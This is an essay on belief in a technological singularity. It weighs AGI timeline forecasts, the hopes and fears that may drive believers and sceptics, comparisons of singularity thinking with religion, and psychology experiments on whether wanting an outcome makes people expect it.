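# Belief in a Technological Singularity: Over-Investment, Wishful Thinking and How to Judge Them

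## What believers in a singularity expect, and what over-investment means

A technological singularity is a predicted point at which machines surpass human intelligence and change becomes too fast to foresee. The mathematician I. J. Good set out the central argument in the 1960s, the computer scientist and novelist Vernor Vinge popularized the term "singularity", and the inventor Ray Kurzweil proposed the dates many people now associate with it. Some people who expect a singularity hope it will end death and scarcity, while others fear it will wipe out humanity. Critics say both groups believe in it because of what they get from the belief.

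Much of the current debate uses less dramatic terms than "singularity". Transformative AI is AI that changes the world at least as much as the industrial revolution did. Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is a system that matches humans across most mental work, though definitions vary widely. A timeline is a person's forecast of when a given level of AI will arrive, and a credence is the probability a person gives to a claim. "Believer" here means anyone, right or wrong, who expects a singularity or transformative AI within a few decades, whether with hope or with fear.

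### From Good to Kurzweil

Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, opened by claiming that human survival depends on building an ultraintelligent machine early. He defined this as a machine that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. Since designing machines is one of those activities, the machine could design a better machine, which could design a better one still, and human intelligence would fall far behind. Good called this an "intelligence explosion". He concluded that the first ultraintelligent machine is the last invention people need ever make, provided that it is docile enough to tell them how to control it. He thought it more likely than not that someone would build one before the end of the twentieth century. Three years earlier, according to *Machines of Loving Grace* (2025), a critical history of the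 idea, he had expected a computer able to design better computers by 1978, at a cost of about $500 million, give or take a factor of ten.

In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, a paper for a symposium that NASA co-sponsored, Vinge (1993) quoted Good at length and added other ways that superhuman intelligence might arise. It might appear in computers, in large networks, in people very closely linked to computers, or in people with biologically improved intellects. His confidence rested mostly on the steady progress of computer hardware. The writer Charles Platt had pointed out that AI enthusiasts had spent thirty years promising such things within the next thirty, so Vinge gave specific dates and said he would be surprised if the event came before 2005 or after 2030. He wrote that if the singularity never came, hardware progress would level off because engineers could not automate the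 design work, and nothing would ever "wake up".

Vinge wrote about the singularity with unease. He counted human extinction among the possible outcomes and admitted that he would sometimes feel more comfortable watching from a thousand years away than from twenty.

In Science Friday's radio interview *‘The Singularity Is Nearer,’ Says Futurist Ray Kurzweil* (2024), Kurzweil, who is hopeful about the singularity, repeated his 1999 forecast that by 2029 a computer will be able to do anything a human can do. He got the date from a plot of how much computation a dollar buys, which is a straight line on a logarithmic scale, and from his guess that matching a human takes about a trillion calculations per second. He puts the singularity at 2045 and defines it as people connecting their brains to computers in the cloud and thinking with both.

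Kurzweil explains the line by what he calls the law of accelerating returns. People use their best tools to make better tools, so progress compounds. He extends the pattern back through human history to the evolution of life. *Machines of Loving Grace* objects that his chart for this shows a countdown to the present on a logarithmic scale, which is not evidence of an exponential trend. The objection doesn't affect the figures for computing prices, but it weakens the claim that they belong to some larger law.

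### Where expert forecasts stand

As of late 2026, forecasts of when AGI will arrive differ by decades. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) describes a survey carried out in April and May, in which the median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel will agree before 2100 that AGI exists. If that happens, the median date is 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. Superforecasters, people with unusually good records of prediction, put the median at 2047. The survey counts a system as AGI only if it is on sale and outperforms a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, expects AGI much sooner, by which he means a system with the full range of human cognitive abilities. In Tom's Guide's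 *Google's AI chief says human-level AI could arrive by 2028* (2026) he gives it two to three years, against five to ten in December 2025, though The Free Press Journal's *'It's Soon'* (2026) notes that outlets disagree about his earlier figures. In the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Daniel Kokotajlo's median moved from late 2029 to mid-2028 for a narrower milestone, the point at which an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI to write software. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* (2026) covers a small online poll of 103 researchers by the outlet Cybernews, in which 22.3% answered that AGI already exists and 3.9% that nobody can ever build it. People who disagree about whether AGI already exists are probably not all using the same definition, so definitions account for some of this spread.

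Multiplying the panel's two medians suggests that the typical expert sees about a 40% chance of AGI by 2050, on a demanding definition. This estimate is rough because the medians answer separate questions. Many of these experts would therefore count as believers, or nearly so. The problem with believers, if there is one, can't simply be that they hold an eccentric view.

### Motivated reasoning and wishful thinking

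Motivated reasoning is seeking or weighing evidence so as to reach a conclusion one has a reason to want, usually without noticing. A person can do this without inventing evidence. For example, they may read a study that suits them once, but go through an unwelcome one line by line until they find a flaw, which most studies have. Wishful thinking is the kind of motivated reasoning in which wanting an outcome makes a person more confident that it will happen.

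Wanting to believe something is different from wanting it to happen, and the difference matters for people who expect catastrophe. Someone who dreads human extinction isn't thinking wishfully when she predicts it, but she may still have reasons to want the belief. Perhaps it makes her work feel important or keeps her among friends. A critic who checks only for the Maes–Garreau law, the claim that people predict welcome technologies will arrive just in time to benefit them, will miss these motives.

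### Three faults under one name

Over-investment means staking so much hope, identity, money or career on a belief that one holds it too firmly or acts on it too strongly. The term combines excessive confidence, high personal stakes and disproportionate action. A person can have any one of these without the others, and each needs a different remedy, so it helps to consider three imaginary people.

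Suppose, for illustration, that the evidence supports a 20% chance of AGI by 2035, and a retired man leaves an enthusiastic lecture believing the chance is 90%. His only error is that his estimate is too high. He has no money or friendships that depend on the belief, and he would willingly lower his estimate if someone took him through the counterarguments. He bets his brother a dinner on it, which is roughly proportionate to his confidence and his fixed pension.

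Suppose a safety researcher puts the chance of a singularity at 20%, and the evidence supports that figure. She chose work she would think worthwhile even at 10%, and she still saves for old age. But her salary, her reputation and most of her friends come from a field that exists because people expect AGI, and lowering her estimate to 1% would put all of them at risk. She has made no error so far, but these stakes may bias her response to new evidence, and nobody can detect that risk from her present forecast.

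The third person gives a 5% chance that AI will cure most cancers within five years. Suppose this figure is right. He then skips the screening his doctor recommends, reasoning that AI will be able to cure cancer by the time he needs treatment. He could change his mind tomorrow and book the screening with a phone call. Skipping it would make some sense if he thought the chance of a cure was 95% rather than 5%.

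A proportionate response to a small credence can still be large. Homeowners insure against fires that they consider very unlikely. In the simplest case, a loss L has probability p, and a precaution costing C would certainly prevent it. The precaution is worth taking when p × L is greater than C, so someone who gives 5% to a catastrophe can be justified in spending heavily to prevent it. The man who skips his screening fails the same test, because he saves an hour and accepts a 95% chance that the cure he is counting on won't come.

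Only evidence can show that a credence is inflated, however bold it sounds. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with 18 months of results. Superforecasters, the public and AI experts had mostly expected slower progress than occurred, while the leaders of AI companies had expected slightly faster progress. In August 2025 Todd had predicted that AI would reach 32% on FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026. That was higher than most forecasts, but by September 2026 the score was 94%. He also notes that, as most forecasters expected, large effects on employment and GDP have not appeared. Todd has argued publicly that AGI could come by 2030, so he is not a neutral judge, and a forecast about a mathematics test is very different from a forecast about a singularity. Still, forecasts that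 critics took for hype turned out to be too cautious on several measures.

Real people are harder to sort than imaginary ones. Kurzweil traces his interest in future technology to his father's death, and *Machines of Loving Grace* describes his plan to have an AI recreate his father from papers, DNA and memories, which gives him a very large stake in the technology arriving. According to TIME, he also takes 80 pills a day to live until medical progress adds a year to his life expectancy for every year that passes. He expects to reach that point between 2029 and 2035. For somebody who is sure of that, taking the pills is a small effort, even if it looks extravagant. If he is making a mistake, it may well be that he is too confident in his forecast, but neither his wish to recreate his father nor his pill-taking can show that he is.

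### Believing that and believing in

Anna Salamon drew a distinction that helps with cases like this in *Believing In*, a 2024 post on the forum LessWrong. She had once asked volunteers to write down something they believed, expecting predictions, and got answers such as "kindness" and "the environment". At first she thought these answers were confused, but she later decided that people use the word "believe" in two different and equally respectable ways.

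Believing *that* something will happen is a prediction, which Salamon compares to a bet on an outcome that the belief doesn't affect. Whether the outcome would be good should not change the probability one gives it. Believing *in* something is closer to backing a project. Someone who says "I believe in this bakery" is putting resources into it and expects more resources to bring good returns. Goodness matters here because one should prefer to back good projects. It often helps to back them publicly and as part of one's identity, since other people may join in.

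A person's target can differ from their prediction without their being irrational. Salamon gives the example of writing a difficult email. She might aim to finish in three hours, because that target helps her decide how long to spend on each sentence, while predicting that the email will take ten. She reports that she learned to keep target and prediction separate partly through about twenty hours of difficult games, in which she practised playing to win while knowing that she probably wouldn't. This is one person's experience, and she presents her account as a new model that needs critique. One could object that believing in a project is just a prediction about its returns, plus a commitment. Salamon partly agrees, but maintains that the commitment is a choice. Even if the objection is right, predicting that effort will pay off is still different from predicting that the project will succeed.

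Prediction and investment are unusually easy to confuse with AI. Someone who says they believe in AGI may mean that it is coming, that they are working on it, or that it deserves other people's money. Salamon's clean case of prediction also requires that the belief not affect the outcome, but belief in AGI can affect when it arrives, because investors and engineers who expect it soon put in money and work that may bring it sooner if there are enough of them. A founder can therefore reasonably back a project with a 10% chance of success. The problem arises when the confidence that helps the founder run the project raises the probability they give to an official.

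Some statements are both forecasts and calls to act. Tom's Guide notes that Hassabis has acknowledged using some of his urgent language to make governments, economists and the public take AI more seriously. Listeners therefore have to work out how much of the urgency is forecast and how much is a call to act, though his acknowledgment doesn't show that he doubts his own dates. Salamon's test for separating honest advocacy from deception is whether a statement would still have its intended effect if listeners could see the process that produced it. "I think this is likely, and I am also trying to wake you up" would pass this test, but a date that someone has quietly moved forward to get attention would fail it.

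### Whether it is true, why people hold it, what to do

Arguments about believers seem to go wrong most often when people treat the answer to one question as the answer to another. Whether the forecast is true depends on machines, research and economics, while the reasons a person believes it have to do with that person. What should be done depends on the forecast and on the downsides of acting and of waiting.

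People can argue about whether the forecast is true without mentioning anyone's hopes. The philosopher David Thorstad does this in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, which Riley Harris summarises. Thorstad disputes the claim that AI will take at most years or months to become many times more intelligent than the cleverest human. He argues that ideas get harder to find. Between 1971 and 2014, chipmakers kept up their rate of improvement only by using far more money and labour, while their research productivity fell, on one leading estimate, by a factor of eighteen. He adds that the number of transistors in the best circuits rose about 33 million times between 1972 and 2022, but computers did not become 33 million times more intelligent. One reader countered that standard models of economic growth predict runaway growth even when ideas get harder to find, as long as AI can replace most human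 labour and the economy can keep producing more of it. Another reader would call it a singularity if the economy grew more than tenfold in a decade, which is a different claim from the one Thorstad disputes. The dispute isn't settled, but these arguments are all relevant to whether the forecast is true.

The genetic fallacy is concluding that a claim is false because of why someone came to believe it. Kurzweil's grief, for example, has no effect on the price of computation. Motive becomes relevant when a listener cannot check an argument and relies on the speaker's word. An official who cannot assess Kurzweil's chart has reason to trust him less on learning what he hopes to gain. That does not show that his date is wrong, so the official should look for better evidence. Judging whole groups by their motives can also mislead because of selection effects, which are patterns produced by who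 joins a group or gets counted, not by any change in what its members believe. If hopeful people with short timelines are the ones who join, the group will look biased even if hope did not change anyone's estimate.

A forecast also doesn't settle what to do. Good and Vinge expected much the same event. Good wanted the machine built early for the sake of human survival. Vinge thought competition made the event impossible to prevent, and hoped only that people could influence how it began. Someone else could share their forecast and want governments to stop the work altogether. A sceptic who gives the event a 5% chance might still pay for precautions.

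Someone judging the charge against believers can therefore check, in order, what a person might gain from the belief, whether that motive changes forecasts, and whether selection or incentives would explain the pattern just as well. They can then look at how the group affects its members, apply the same test to sceptics, consider the effect on decisions, and finally choose safeguards.

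## What people gain from believing in AI salvation or AI doom

A belief can reward the person who holds it whether or not it is true. Someone who expects AI to cure ageing may dread death a little less for as long as they expect it. Listing such rewards is the first step in judging the charge against believers, and the easiest, because nearly any large belief about the future will comfort or flatter somebody. A critic can use the list only to decide where to look for bias.

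### Escape from death

In his 1988 book *Mind Children*, the roboticist Hans Moravec imagined moving a person's mind from the brain into a machine. A robot surgeon opens the skull of a conscious patient and scans the outermost layer of the brain. It writes a program that behaves as that layer does, and the patient presses a button to switch between the program and the tissue. When the patient can no longer notice a difference, the surgeon cuts the layer away and starts on the next. By the end, the skull is empty and the old body dies, while the program carries on the patient's thoughts in a new body.

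Whether anyone survives this operation depends on what a person is. For Moravec, a person is a pattern that currently runs on a brain, so moving the pattern moves the person. The philosopher Diane Proudfoot, who examined such hopes in *Software Immortals* (2012), calls this view patternism. If patternism is wrong, the patient has died and left a copy that sincerely reports having survived. It is hard to think of a test that would distinguish survival from copying, since the copy would pass any test the patient could. People's wishes can therefore influence their judgment more here than in a forecast of chip prices, which can be checked against new figures every year.

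The Extropians, a circle of futurists that formed in California around 1990, hoped for much more than survival. Ozy Brennan, in *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*, defines extropianism as the belief that people should settle outer space and create or become countless kinds of minds very different from present humanity. The group listed "dynamic optimism" among its principles. That sounds like the believing *in* that Anna Salamon described, where people commit to a project partly because commitment helps it succeed. It makes an Extropian's optimistic forecast hard to interpret, because it may reflect a commitment to optimism rather than what the person expects.

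Kurzweil is open about his hopes and probably wouldn't find them embarrassing. According to The Guardian's *God in the Machine*, many transhumanists (people who want to use technology to overcome human limits) see themselves, as he does, as heirs of the Enlightenment who rely on reason and evidence, though they sometimes slip into talk of "transcendence" and "eternal life". The science journalist John Horgan (2025), in *The Singularity Cult*, writes that Kurzweil's yearning for immortality would be endearing if Kurzweil and his allies had less influence. When Horgan debated Kurzweil at a conference in 2008, Horgan told the audience that medicine had made little or no progress against cancer and schizophrenia. His remark about yearning adds nothing to that argument, which is about the forecast and which people can check.

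In a talk, the computer scientist Pattie Maes pointed to a pattern among her colleagues that is known as the Maes–Garreau law. The motive behind it is also the wish to escape death.

### The end of scarcity, and Good's change of mind

Before he wrote the paper that made him famous, Good (1959) wrote in *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata* that once a machine can design a better machine, people will hand over all the problems of science and technology to machines and will no longer need to work. He thought this might lead to "a Utopia or to the extermination of the human race", depending on how the machines handled the problem, and that the important thing was to give them the aim of serving human beings. In a 1962 chapter, he added that the machines would have to give good political and economic advice just to make up for the trouble they caused. He expected overpopulation, because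 there would be no more disease, and unemployment, because robots would be so efficient.

By 1965 Good was more hopeful, or more desperate. He opened his paper by claiming that human survival depends on the early construction of an ultraintelligent machine, which is one of the clearest statements of belief in salvation by AI. The filmmaker James Barrat looked for the reasons behind this belief in *Why a superintelligent machine may be the last thing we ever invent*. During the Second World War Good had broken German codes at Bletchley Park alongside Alan Turing, using some of the first electronic computers. His father had fled pogroms in Poland. A friend told Barrat that Good felt strongly about three things: the war, the Holocaust and the British state's treatment of Turing, whom a court convicted for a homosexual relationship. Barrat suggests that someone who had seen machines help to save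 the world in the 1940s might look to a cleverer machine when nuclear war threatened in the 1960s.

This is plausible, but it is Barrat's reconstruction. Good gave a different account in a 1996 interview, saying he wrote the paper after looking into artificial neural networks, programs loosely modelled on brain cells. He thought they were as likely as ordinary programming to produce an intelligent machine. The dates partly support him, since his 1959 report on perceptrons, an early kind of neural network, already described the intelligence explosion three years before the Cuban Missile Crisis. Both accounts could be true. Neural networks would explain why Good thought the machine was possible, and the war would explain why he thought it would save people. A critic who shows that the war led Good to hope for rescue has not yet addressed his belief that the machine could be built.

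In 1998, when he was 82, Good took back the hopeful part in a short third-person biography that the IEEE Computer Society requested when it gave him an award. He quoted his opening sentence about survival and wrote that he "now suspects that 'survival' should be replaced by 'extinction'". He thought international competition would make it impossible to stop machines from taking over, and he compared humanity to lemmings. Nobody read the biography aloud at the ceremony, but his former assistant Leslie Pendleton later gave Barrat a copy.

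Good's change of mind can support either side. Hope evidently did not fix his view for life, since he stopped believing that the machine would save humanity, and his reason was not a comforting one. But he never stopped predicting the machine itself. A critic could reply that he was attached all along to the importance of his prediction, which remained just as important when he came to expect disaster. I would not put much weight on either reading, because the evidence is a few sentences in an unpublished note.

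### A purpose, and the credit for being early

In *The tyranny of the god scenario*, Michael Wulfsohn (2018) describes how one idea came to dominate his thinking. The "god scenario" is the sudden arrival, within a few decades, of a superintelligent machine with complete power over humanity. If asked, he would have put the chance of this well below 50%. But he paid only lip service to other possibilities, such as slow progress or a wait of centuries, and didn't want them to be valid. He says the scenario attracted him because he liked science fiction, his self-esteem rested partly on intelligence, and he got great satisfaction from working on whatever he thought was humanity's most important problem.

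He reduced its influence on him partly by developing a competing motive. His research led him to think about other scenarios in concrete detail, and he came to feel he could contribute more in those, so he began to want them to be more likely. He admits he can't tell whether this changed his estimates.

Wulfsohn's account is one person's memory, but it suggests that people's forecasts may not reveal their motives. The probability he stated was modest throughout, yet the scenario captured his attention, affecting which ideas he had and how he felt like spending his time.

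Credit for having seen the singularity coming is a more doubtful reward, because it depends on what the people around the believer think of the idea. Wulfsohn hesitated to mention it to people who might think less of his judgement. In 1965, Good felt he had to say that his remarks might strike some readers as fanciful. People in their position lost esteem by holding the belief, at least outside a small circle. That has changed. Horgan, who treated the singularity as a joke in 2008, now says that some of the world's richest men are drawn to some version of it. The prospect of status therefore explains a newcomer's belief in 2026 better than it explains Good's.

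### The comparison with religion

Critics have compared this combination of immortality, abundance, a mission and advance knowledge of the end to religion. The best-known jibe is "the rapture of the nerds", after the belief of some Christians that God will take the faithful up to heaven before the world's last troubles. Dejan Grba (2025), in *Insidious Imaginaries*, records the variant "the rapture of the geeks" and writes of infantile fantasies of omnipotence and immortality. Hava Tirosh-Samuelson makes the comparison more politely in the title of an essay, *Transhumanism as a Secularist Faith*.

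Nobody can weigh a jibe, but there is an argument behind it, which runs roughly like this:

1. Stories about the singularity have the same parts as Jewish and Christian stories about the end of the world.
2. They have the same parts because believers inherited the old story, or because the same fears and longings produced both.
3. People who believe something for such reasons are poor guides to whether it will happen.

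It would follow that governments should give these forecasts little weight.

Robert Geraci, a scholar of religion, has done the most to support the first premise. He calls the outlook of Moravec and Kurzweil "Apocalyptic AI", and Geraci and Robinson trace its structure to texts such as 4 Ezra, 2 Baruch and the Book of Revelation. Like those texts, the AI writers divide the world in two, setting mind against body and machine against biology. The ancient authors felt alienated from a corrupt world, much as Moravec feels alienated by the limits of biological minds, which learn slowly. Both look forward to a new world where people will live in better bodies or without bodies. The theologian Michael DeLashmutt similarly reads Moravec and Kurzweil as promising an end to human finitude.

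In 2008 the sociologist James Hughes, himself a transhumanist, sorted secular end-time stories using terms from Christian theology. Premillennialists expect things to get worse until some outside power ends the old order. Postmillennialists expect people to build the good age themselves through steady effort, and amillennialists think it is already under way in some movement or institution. Kurzweil, who projects smooth curves of progress, looks postmillennial on this scheme, while someone who expects a sudden machine takeover is closer to premillennial. The difference matters because people who expect rescue or ruin from outside have less reason to act.

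The likeness to religion is real for Moravec and Kurzweil, but it is easy to exaggerate. Moravec wrote that superintelligence is not perfection, whereas believers usually describe heaven as perfect. The Singularity Institute, a research group now called the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, denied that its job was to predict whether the intelligence explosion would go well or badly. It noted that trying to intervene would be pointless if the outcome were predetermined.

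The most interesting evidence on the second premise comes from India. *Artificial Intelligence and Apocalypse*, from CenSAMM, a centre that studies apocalyptic movements, reports that ideas like Moravec's and Kurzweil's were practically absent there in the late twentieth and early twenty-first centuries. If people arrived at the singularity just by looking at trends in computing, one might expect Indian engineers to have arrived at it too, so the finding favours inheritance. But it also fits the explanation that the idea spreads through particular books and websites and hadn't yet reached many people in India. CenSAMM links the recent growth in Indian advocates to science fiction and the spread of the internet.

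Hopes of AI salvation and fears of AI doom may also occur together for a more ordinary reason. Anyone who thinks a technology will be extremely powerful will expect both its benefits and its dangers to be extreme. Someone during the Second World War could have thought that building nuclear weapons was both vital and terribly dangerous, without drawing on biblical prophecy.

### A shared plot and a real asteroid

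Even if both premises are true, the conclusion still depends on the third, which is the weakest. Ruby Thelot (2026) unintentionally shows why in *The AI Apocalypse*. Thelot finds six stages in stories of this type: a corrupt world, a prophecy, a time of suffering, a threat to humanity's survival, an intervention, and a utopia. Thelot fits AI into all six and infers from this that the warnings are less important for policy and more interesting as an expression of repressed ancient anxieties.

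But one of Thelot's examples of an intervention is scientists working out at the last second how to divert an asteroid. If astronomers did find an asteroid on course for Earth, their warnings would fit the stages quite well, with a prophecy, a threat to survival and a hoped-for rescue by experts. People would ask to see the asteroid's orbit rather than conclude that it mattered less for policy. A shared plot doesn't show what caused a belief, let alone that the belief is false, because real and invented dangers can both produce that plot.

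Thelot mentions in passing that Wikipedia lists more than 200 dated predictions of the apocalypse. This is a better argument because it concerns how such predictions turn out. It deserves some weight, but less than the number suggests. Nobody would be left to record a correct prediction of human extinction, so survivors would see only failures in any case. Most of the listed predictions also come from religious traditions, whereas a prediction about AI rests on claims about machines that an unbeliever can examine and reject.

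Selmer Bringsjord, Alexander Bringsjord and Paul Bello took the sounder approach in their chapter of *Singularity Hypotheses*, the 2012 collection that also includes Proudfoot's chapter. They first examined the arguments for the singularity and found that these failed, then concluded that people who believe in it anyway are fideists, meaning that they hold the belief on faith. They explicitly did not conclude that the singularity won't happen. One can dispute their verdict on the arguments, now with fourteen more years of evidence, but they were right to assess the arguments before comparing the belief to religion.

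### One creed or many

Calling these beliefs a religion also implies that a group of people shares them. The philosopher Émile Torres and the AI ethicist Timnit Gebru coined the acronym TESCREAL for a bundle of seven outlooks, including transhumanism, extropianism, belief in the singularity, effective altruism (the movement to do as much good as possible using evidence and reason) and longtermism (the view that the distant future has great moral weight). Torres calls the bundle a new secular religion that atheists invented because their lives lacked the meaning and hope that traditional religion gives.

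Brennan, writing in *Asterisk*, a magazine close to effective altruism, objects that this confuses the premises of a conversation with the beliefs of the people having it. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who once hoped for superintelligence and now wants research halted, agrees on very little with the investor Marc Andreessen, who thinks delay will cause deaths. But both think that human minds are not unique, that the future will get strange quickly, and that intelligences descended from humanity should spread across the stars. Brennan compares them to Republicans and Democrats, who would both strike a medieval peasant as believers in voting and equal laws. A label for what they share would help the peasant, but it would be silly to infer from it that a Democrat holds Republican views on tax.

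Brennan's objection is a serious problem for anyone listing motives. An effective altruist may worry about AI without accepting transhumanism, in which case the promise of eternal life cannot be what attracts her. A critic has to show that a particular person wants a particular reward. Brennan is less convincing on whether the movement resembles a religion. Brennan answers that atheists have long looked for meaning in improving this world, and that if this makes a religion, then religion is fine. That answer concedes that people get meaning from these beliefs, which was part of the charge.

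### Amodei on prophets

Some believers dislike the religious tone as much as the critics do. One is Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic and wrote a 2024 essay on what AI might achieve, *Machines of Loving Grace*. (The critical history of the singularity with the same title is unrelated.) The forum post *Dario Amodei Machines of Loving Grace* quotes a passage in which he says he is often turned off by public figures and company leaders who talk as if it were their mission to bring about the world after AGI single-handedly, like prophets leading their people to salvation. He considers it dangerous to see practical technical goals in religious terms.

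Amodei believes most of what the prophets promise, so nobody can put his warning down to hostility. He still faced the same charge himself. *Machina Deus*, a Continuations blog post about the human wish for a god to rule over us, describes his essay as full of numbers and footnotes but with a deep longing underneath. It is hard to see what Amodei could have written to prevent this reading, since more footnotes would only have looked like more cover for the longing.

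Amodei's own language has since become grander. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, he calls the arrival of powerful AI an "inevitable" rite of passage that will reveal humanity's character. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reports that he wrote the essay to jar people and provoke a public debate, and that he remains optimistic provided that AI leaders and governments are candid. A trial that humanity must pass through is a very old religious idea. The word to question, though, is "inevitable", and readers can do so by asking what would stop companies from building such systems, without speculating about Amodei's motives.

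### "I would love to be wrong"

Everything so far fits people who look forward to the singularity, but many believers expect a catastrophe. When accused of wishful thinking, they reply that they would love to be wrong. This defeats the accusation as stated, because they do not want everyone to die. To maintain it, a critic has to name something else that they want.

A writer on the Effective Altruism Forum who goes by Violet Hour distinguishes two ways of being wrong. A researcher who has said for ten years that AI will probably kill everyone might be wrong because somebody unexpectedly finds a way to make AI safe. Her forecast would still have been reasonable when she made it, and she would celebrate. Or a colleague might show her that her argument always had a flaw she should have seen. She would then have to accept that her reasoning was bad, that her projects were worth less than she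 thought, and perhaps that the community she is proud of misled itself. She can sincerely long for the first discovery and resist the second. A commenter replying to Violet Hour adds that identity, reputation and career may depend on the pessimistic belief.

So a pessimist who says "I would love to be wrong" may still have a motive for being pessimistic. Violet Hour claims only that someone who has reached a gloomy conclusion by faulty reasoning won't necessarily welcome the correction. Violet Hour does not claim that pessimists reason worse than other people, and notes that there are plenty of incentives to reach rosier conclusions.

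A stronger claim is that doom is attractive in itself. In late 2022 a man who had spent years among the rationalists, the community around Yudkowsky that tries to improve human reasoning, published an appeal to members who were suffering from fear of AI. He wrote that his own worst period, in 2015 and 2016, brought him close to suicide but was also thrilling. Everything felt epic, and even what to do with the garbage at a workshop seemed to affect whether humanity would survive. He thought many people in the community were using the end of the world as an alcoholic uses drink, thinking hard about AI to avoid some older pain they could not bear to feel. He insisted he was not denying that the risk was real.

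The replies to his appeal are a useful but unscientific sample. Several people recognised themselves. One had ruminated about AI strategy as a form of escape, and had been afraid to stop because friends valued that in them. Another had worried about nuclear war and environmental collapse long before AI seemed serious, and decided years later that it all came from a fear of death. A third knew two people with similar fears about the environment, and suspected that they were anxious first and then found a respectable reason for it. Others did not recognise themselves. One said his inner experience wasn't like that, "not even a little", and that he still thought AGI was likely to wipe out humanity. Another would much rather have spent life building new things, and was disappointed that this wasn't possible.

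These answers support the idea that some people believe because it gives them an outlet for older fears or a feeling of importance. They are weaker evidence that people believe because it relieves them of ordinary duties, such as saving for a pension or mending a quarrel with a parent. Salamon, who has talked with hundreds of people as they came to take the singularity seriously, mostly noticed that the belief added duties. People lost the sense that they were allowed to rest or enjoy their friends, and some agonised over buying a cup of hot cocoa when the money might help to save the world.

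### When nothing could clear a believer

The appeal offered a test for whether fear has taken over. If a person's body is in a state of emergency but their survival does not depend on what they do in the next few minutes, they are not perceiving reality accurately. A critic answered with the example of a man locked in a room who will die of thirst in a few days. The door has a five-digit combination lock, and trying all 100,000 combinations at one a second would take about 28 hours. His survival does not depend on any single minute, but he should still start now and keep going. Someone replied that a pounding heart still won't help him turn the dials, which seems right. People can therefore use the test to notice an unhelpful state of mind, but not to judge whether the danger is real.

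Readers would obviously ask about the real danger from AI, and the author wrote that their need for an answer came from the addiction. The problem with this reasoning is that accepting the diagnosis and demanding evidence for it both count as confirmation. One critic noted that the same reasoning would prove that fans of the Red Sox, a baseball team, are addicts whose objections only show how badly they need help. Another commenter suggested saying instead that some people may feel strongly about AI because of pain that has nothing to do with AI, and then explaining how readers can find out whether they are among them. This version avoids the problem because readers can conclude that the diagnosis doesn't apply to them.

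If a believer's terror counts as evidence that motive is driving her forecast, her calm has to count as evidence against it. Suppose a critic starts out thinking there is a 50% chance that motive is driving the forecast. Suppose also, with invented figures, that 60% of motivated believers are terrified and 30% of unmotivated ones are. If the believer turns out to be terrified, the odds double and the critic should move up to about 67%. If she turns out to be calm, the critic should move down to about 36%. Before finding out, the critic should expect a 45% chance of terror and a 55% chance of calm, and 0.45 × 67% plus 0.55 × 36% is the original 50%. This weighted average always equals the starting probability. A critic who treats terror as a symptom and calm as repression is counting both as evidence of motive, and so learns nothing about her from either.

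A critic can make the same mistake with the whole list of motives. The critic can explain hopeful believers by their fear of death and fearful ones by their need to feel important, and say that anyone who denies both is hiding something. Each explanation is true of somebody. But if they are used together without limits, they cover every possible believer, so finding a motive in a particular believer tells us nothing new. They would also cover the sceptic who finds it comforting that nothing much will change.

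According to Barrat, the statistician Good was an atheist who still gave the existence of God a small positive probability, because someone who starts from zero can never learn from evidence. A critic of believers likewise needs to allow some chance that a person fears AI mainly because of what she has read about it. The critic should also say in advance how such a person would behave. She might lower her estimate of the risk when a good counterargument appears, even if her job depends on keeping it high, or give the same estimate on calm days as on bad ones. If she does these things and the critic remains just as suspicious, the critic is no longer making a claim about her.

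## Whether wanting something makes people believe it

A believer's hopes can distort her forecast only if wanting something changes what people expect. Psychologists who tested for this effect had surprising trouble finding it, though they did find it in some settings. The details of their results help in judging which AI forecasts to suspect.

The broader claim, that motives affect reasoning, has much better support. Kunda (1990) argued in *The Case for Motivated Reasoning* that people who want to be accurate use the methods of reasoning they think most appropriate, while people who want a particular conclusion use the methods most likely to produce it. Kunda found considerable evidence that people tend to reach the conclusions they want, but only as far as they can construct a justification that seems reasonable. A man who would like AI to cure his illness can't just decide to believe that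 it will. He needs a justification, such as a chart or an expert's prediction, and he can easily find both.

Much of this evidence concerns judgments that nobody will ever check. For example, people find a research claim less convincing when it implies bad news for them. But the outcome of a forecast may show that it was wrong. Krizan and Windschitl (2007), in *The Influence of Outcome Desirability on Optimism*, argue that people who expect to find out whether they were right have reason to restrain their hopes, both to avoid being wrong and to avoid disappointment. People might therefore reason wishfully about their own talents and still make fairly sober predictions.

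### Cards and coloured beads

In the 1932 American election, 93% of Roosevelt's supporters expected him to win, and 73% of Hoover's supporters expected Hoover to win. Wishful thinking could explain this, but some voters could also have backed the man they already expected to win, or known something about a candidate that shaped both their preference and their prediction. Krizan and Windschitl therefore reviewed only experiments in which researchers varied what people wanted and people had no control over the outcome.

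In the best-known design, from 1951, Marks asked children to draw from packs of cards after telling them what share were picture cards. Drawing a picture won a point with some packs and lost a point with others. When one card in ten was a picture, almost half the children expected to draw one if it would win them a point, and none did if it would lose them one. Irwin repeated the experiment with students in 1953 and found a much smaller gap. Across all the packs, 61% expected a picture card when it would win a point and 48% when it would lose one.

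Krizan and Windschitl pooled 12 samples of adults (841 people) and found that wanting an outcome multiplied the odds of predicting it by 2.26. Someone who would predict an outcome half the time when they didn't want it would predict it about 69% of the time when they did. But when experimenters asked for a probability or a level of confidence, the average effect across nine samples (286 people) was close to zero, at 0.01 standard deviations, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.10 to 0.12.

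Several of those samples came from Bar-Hillel and Budescu (1995), in *The Elusive Wishful Thinking Effect*. They showed people a grid or a jar of beads in two colours and asked for the probability that a random draw would be a given colour. Estimates were no higher when that colour would win people money than when it would lose them money. In two of the four experiments, the estimates leaned slightly towards pessimism.

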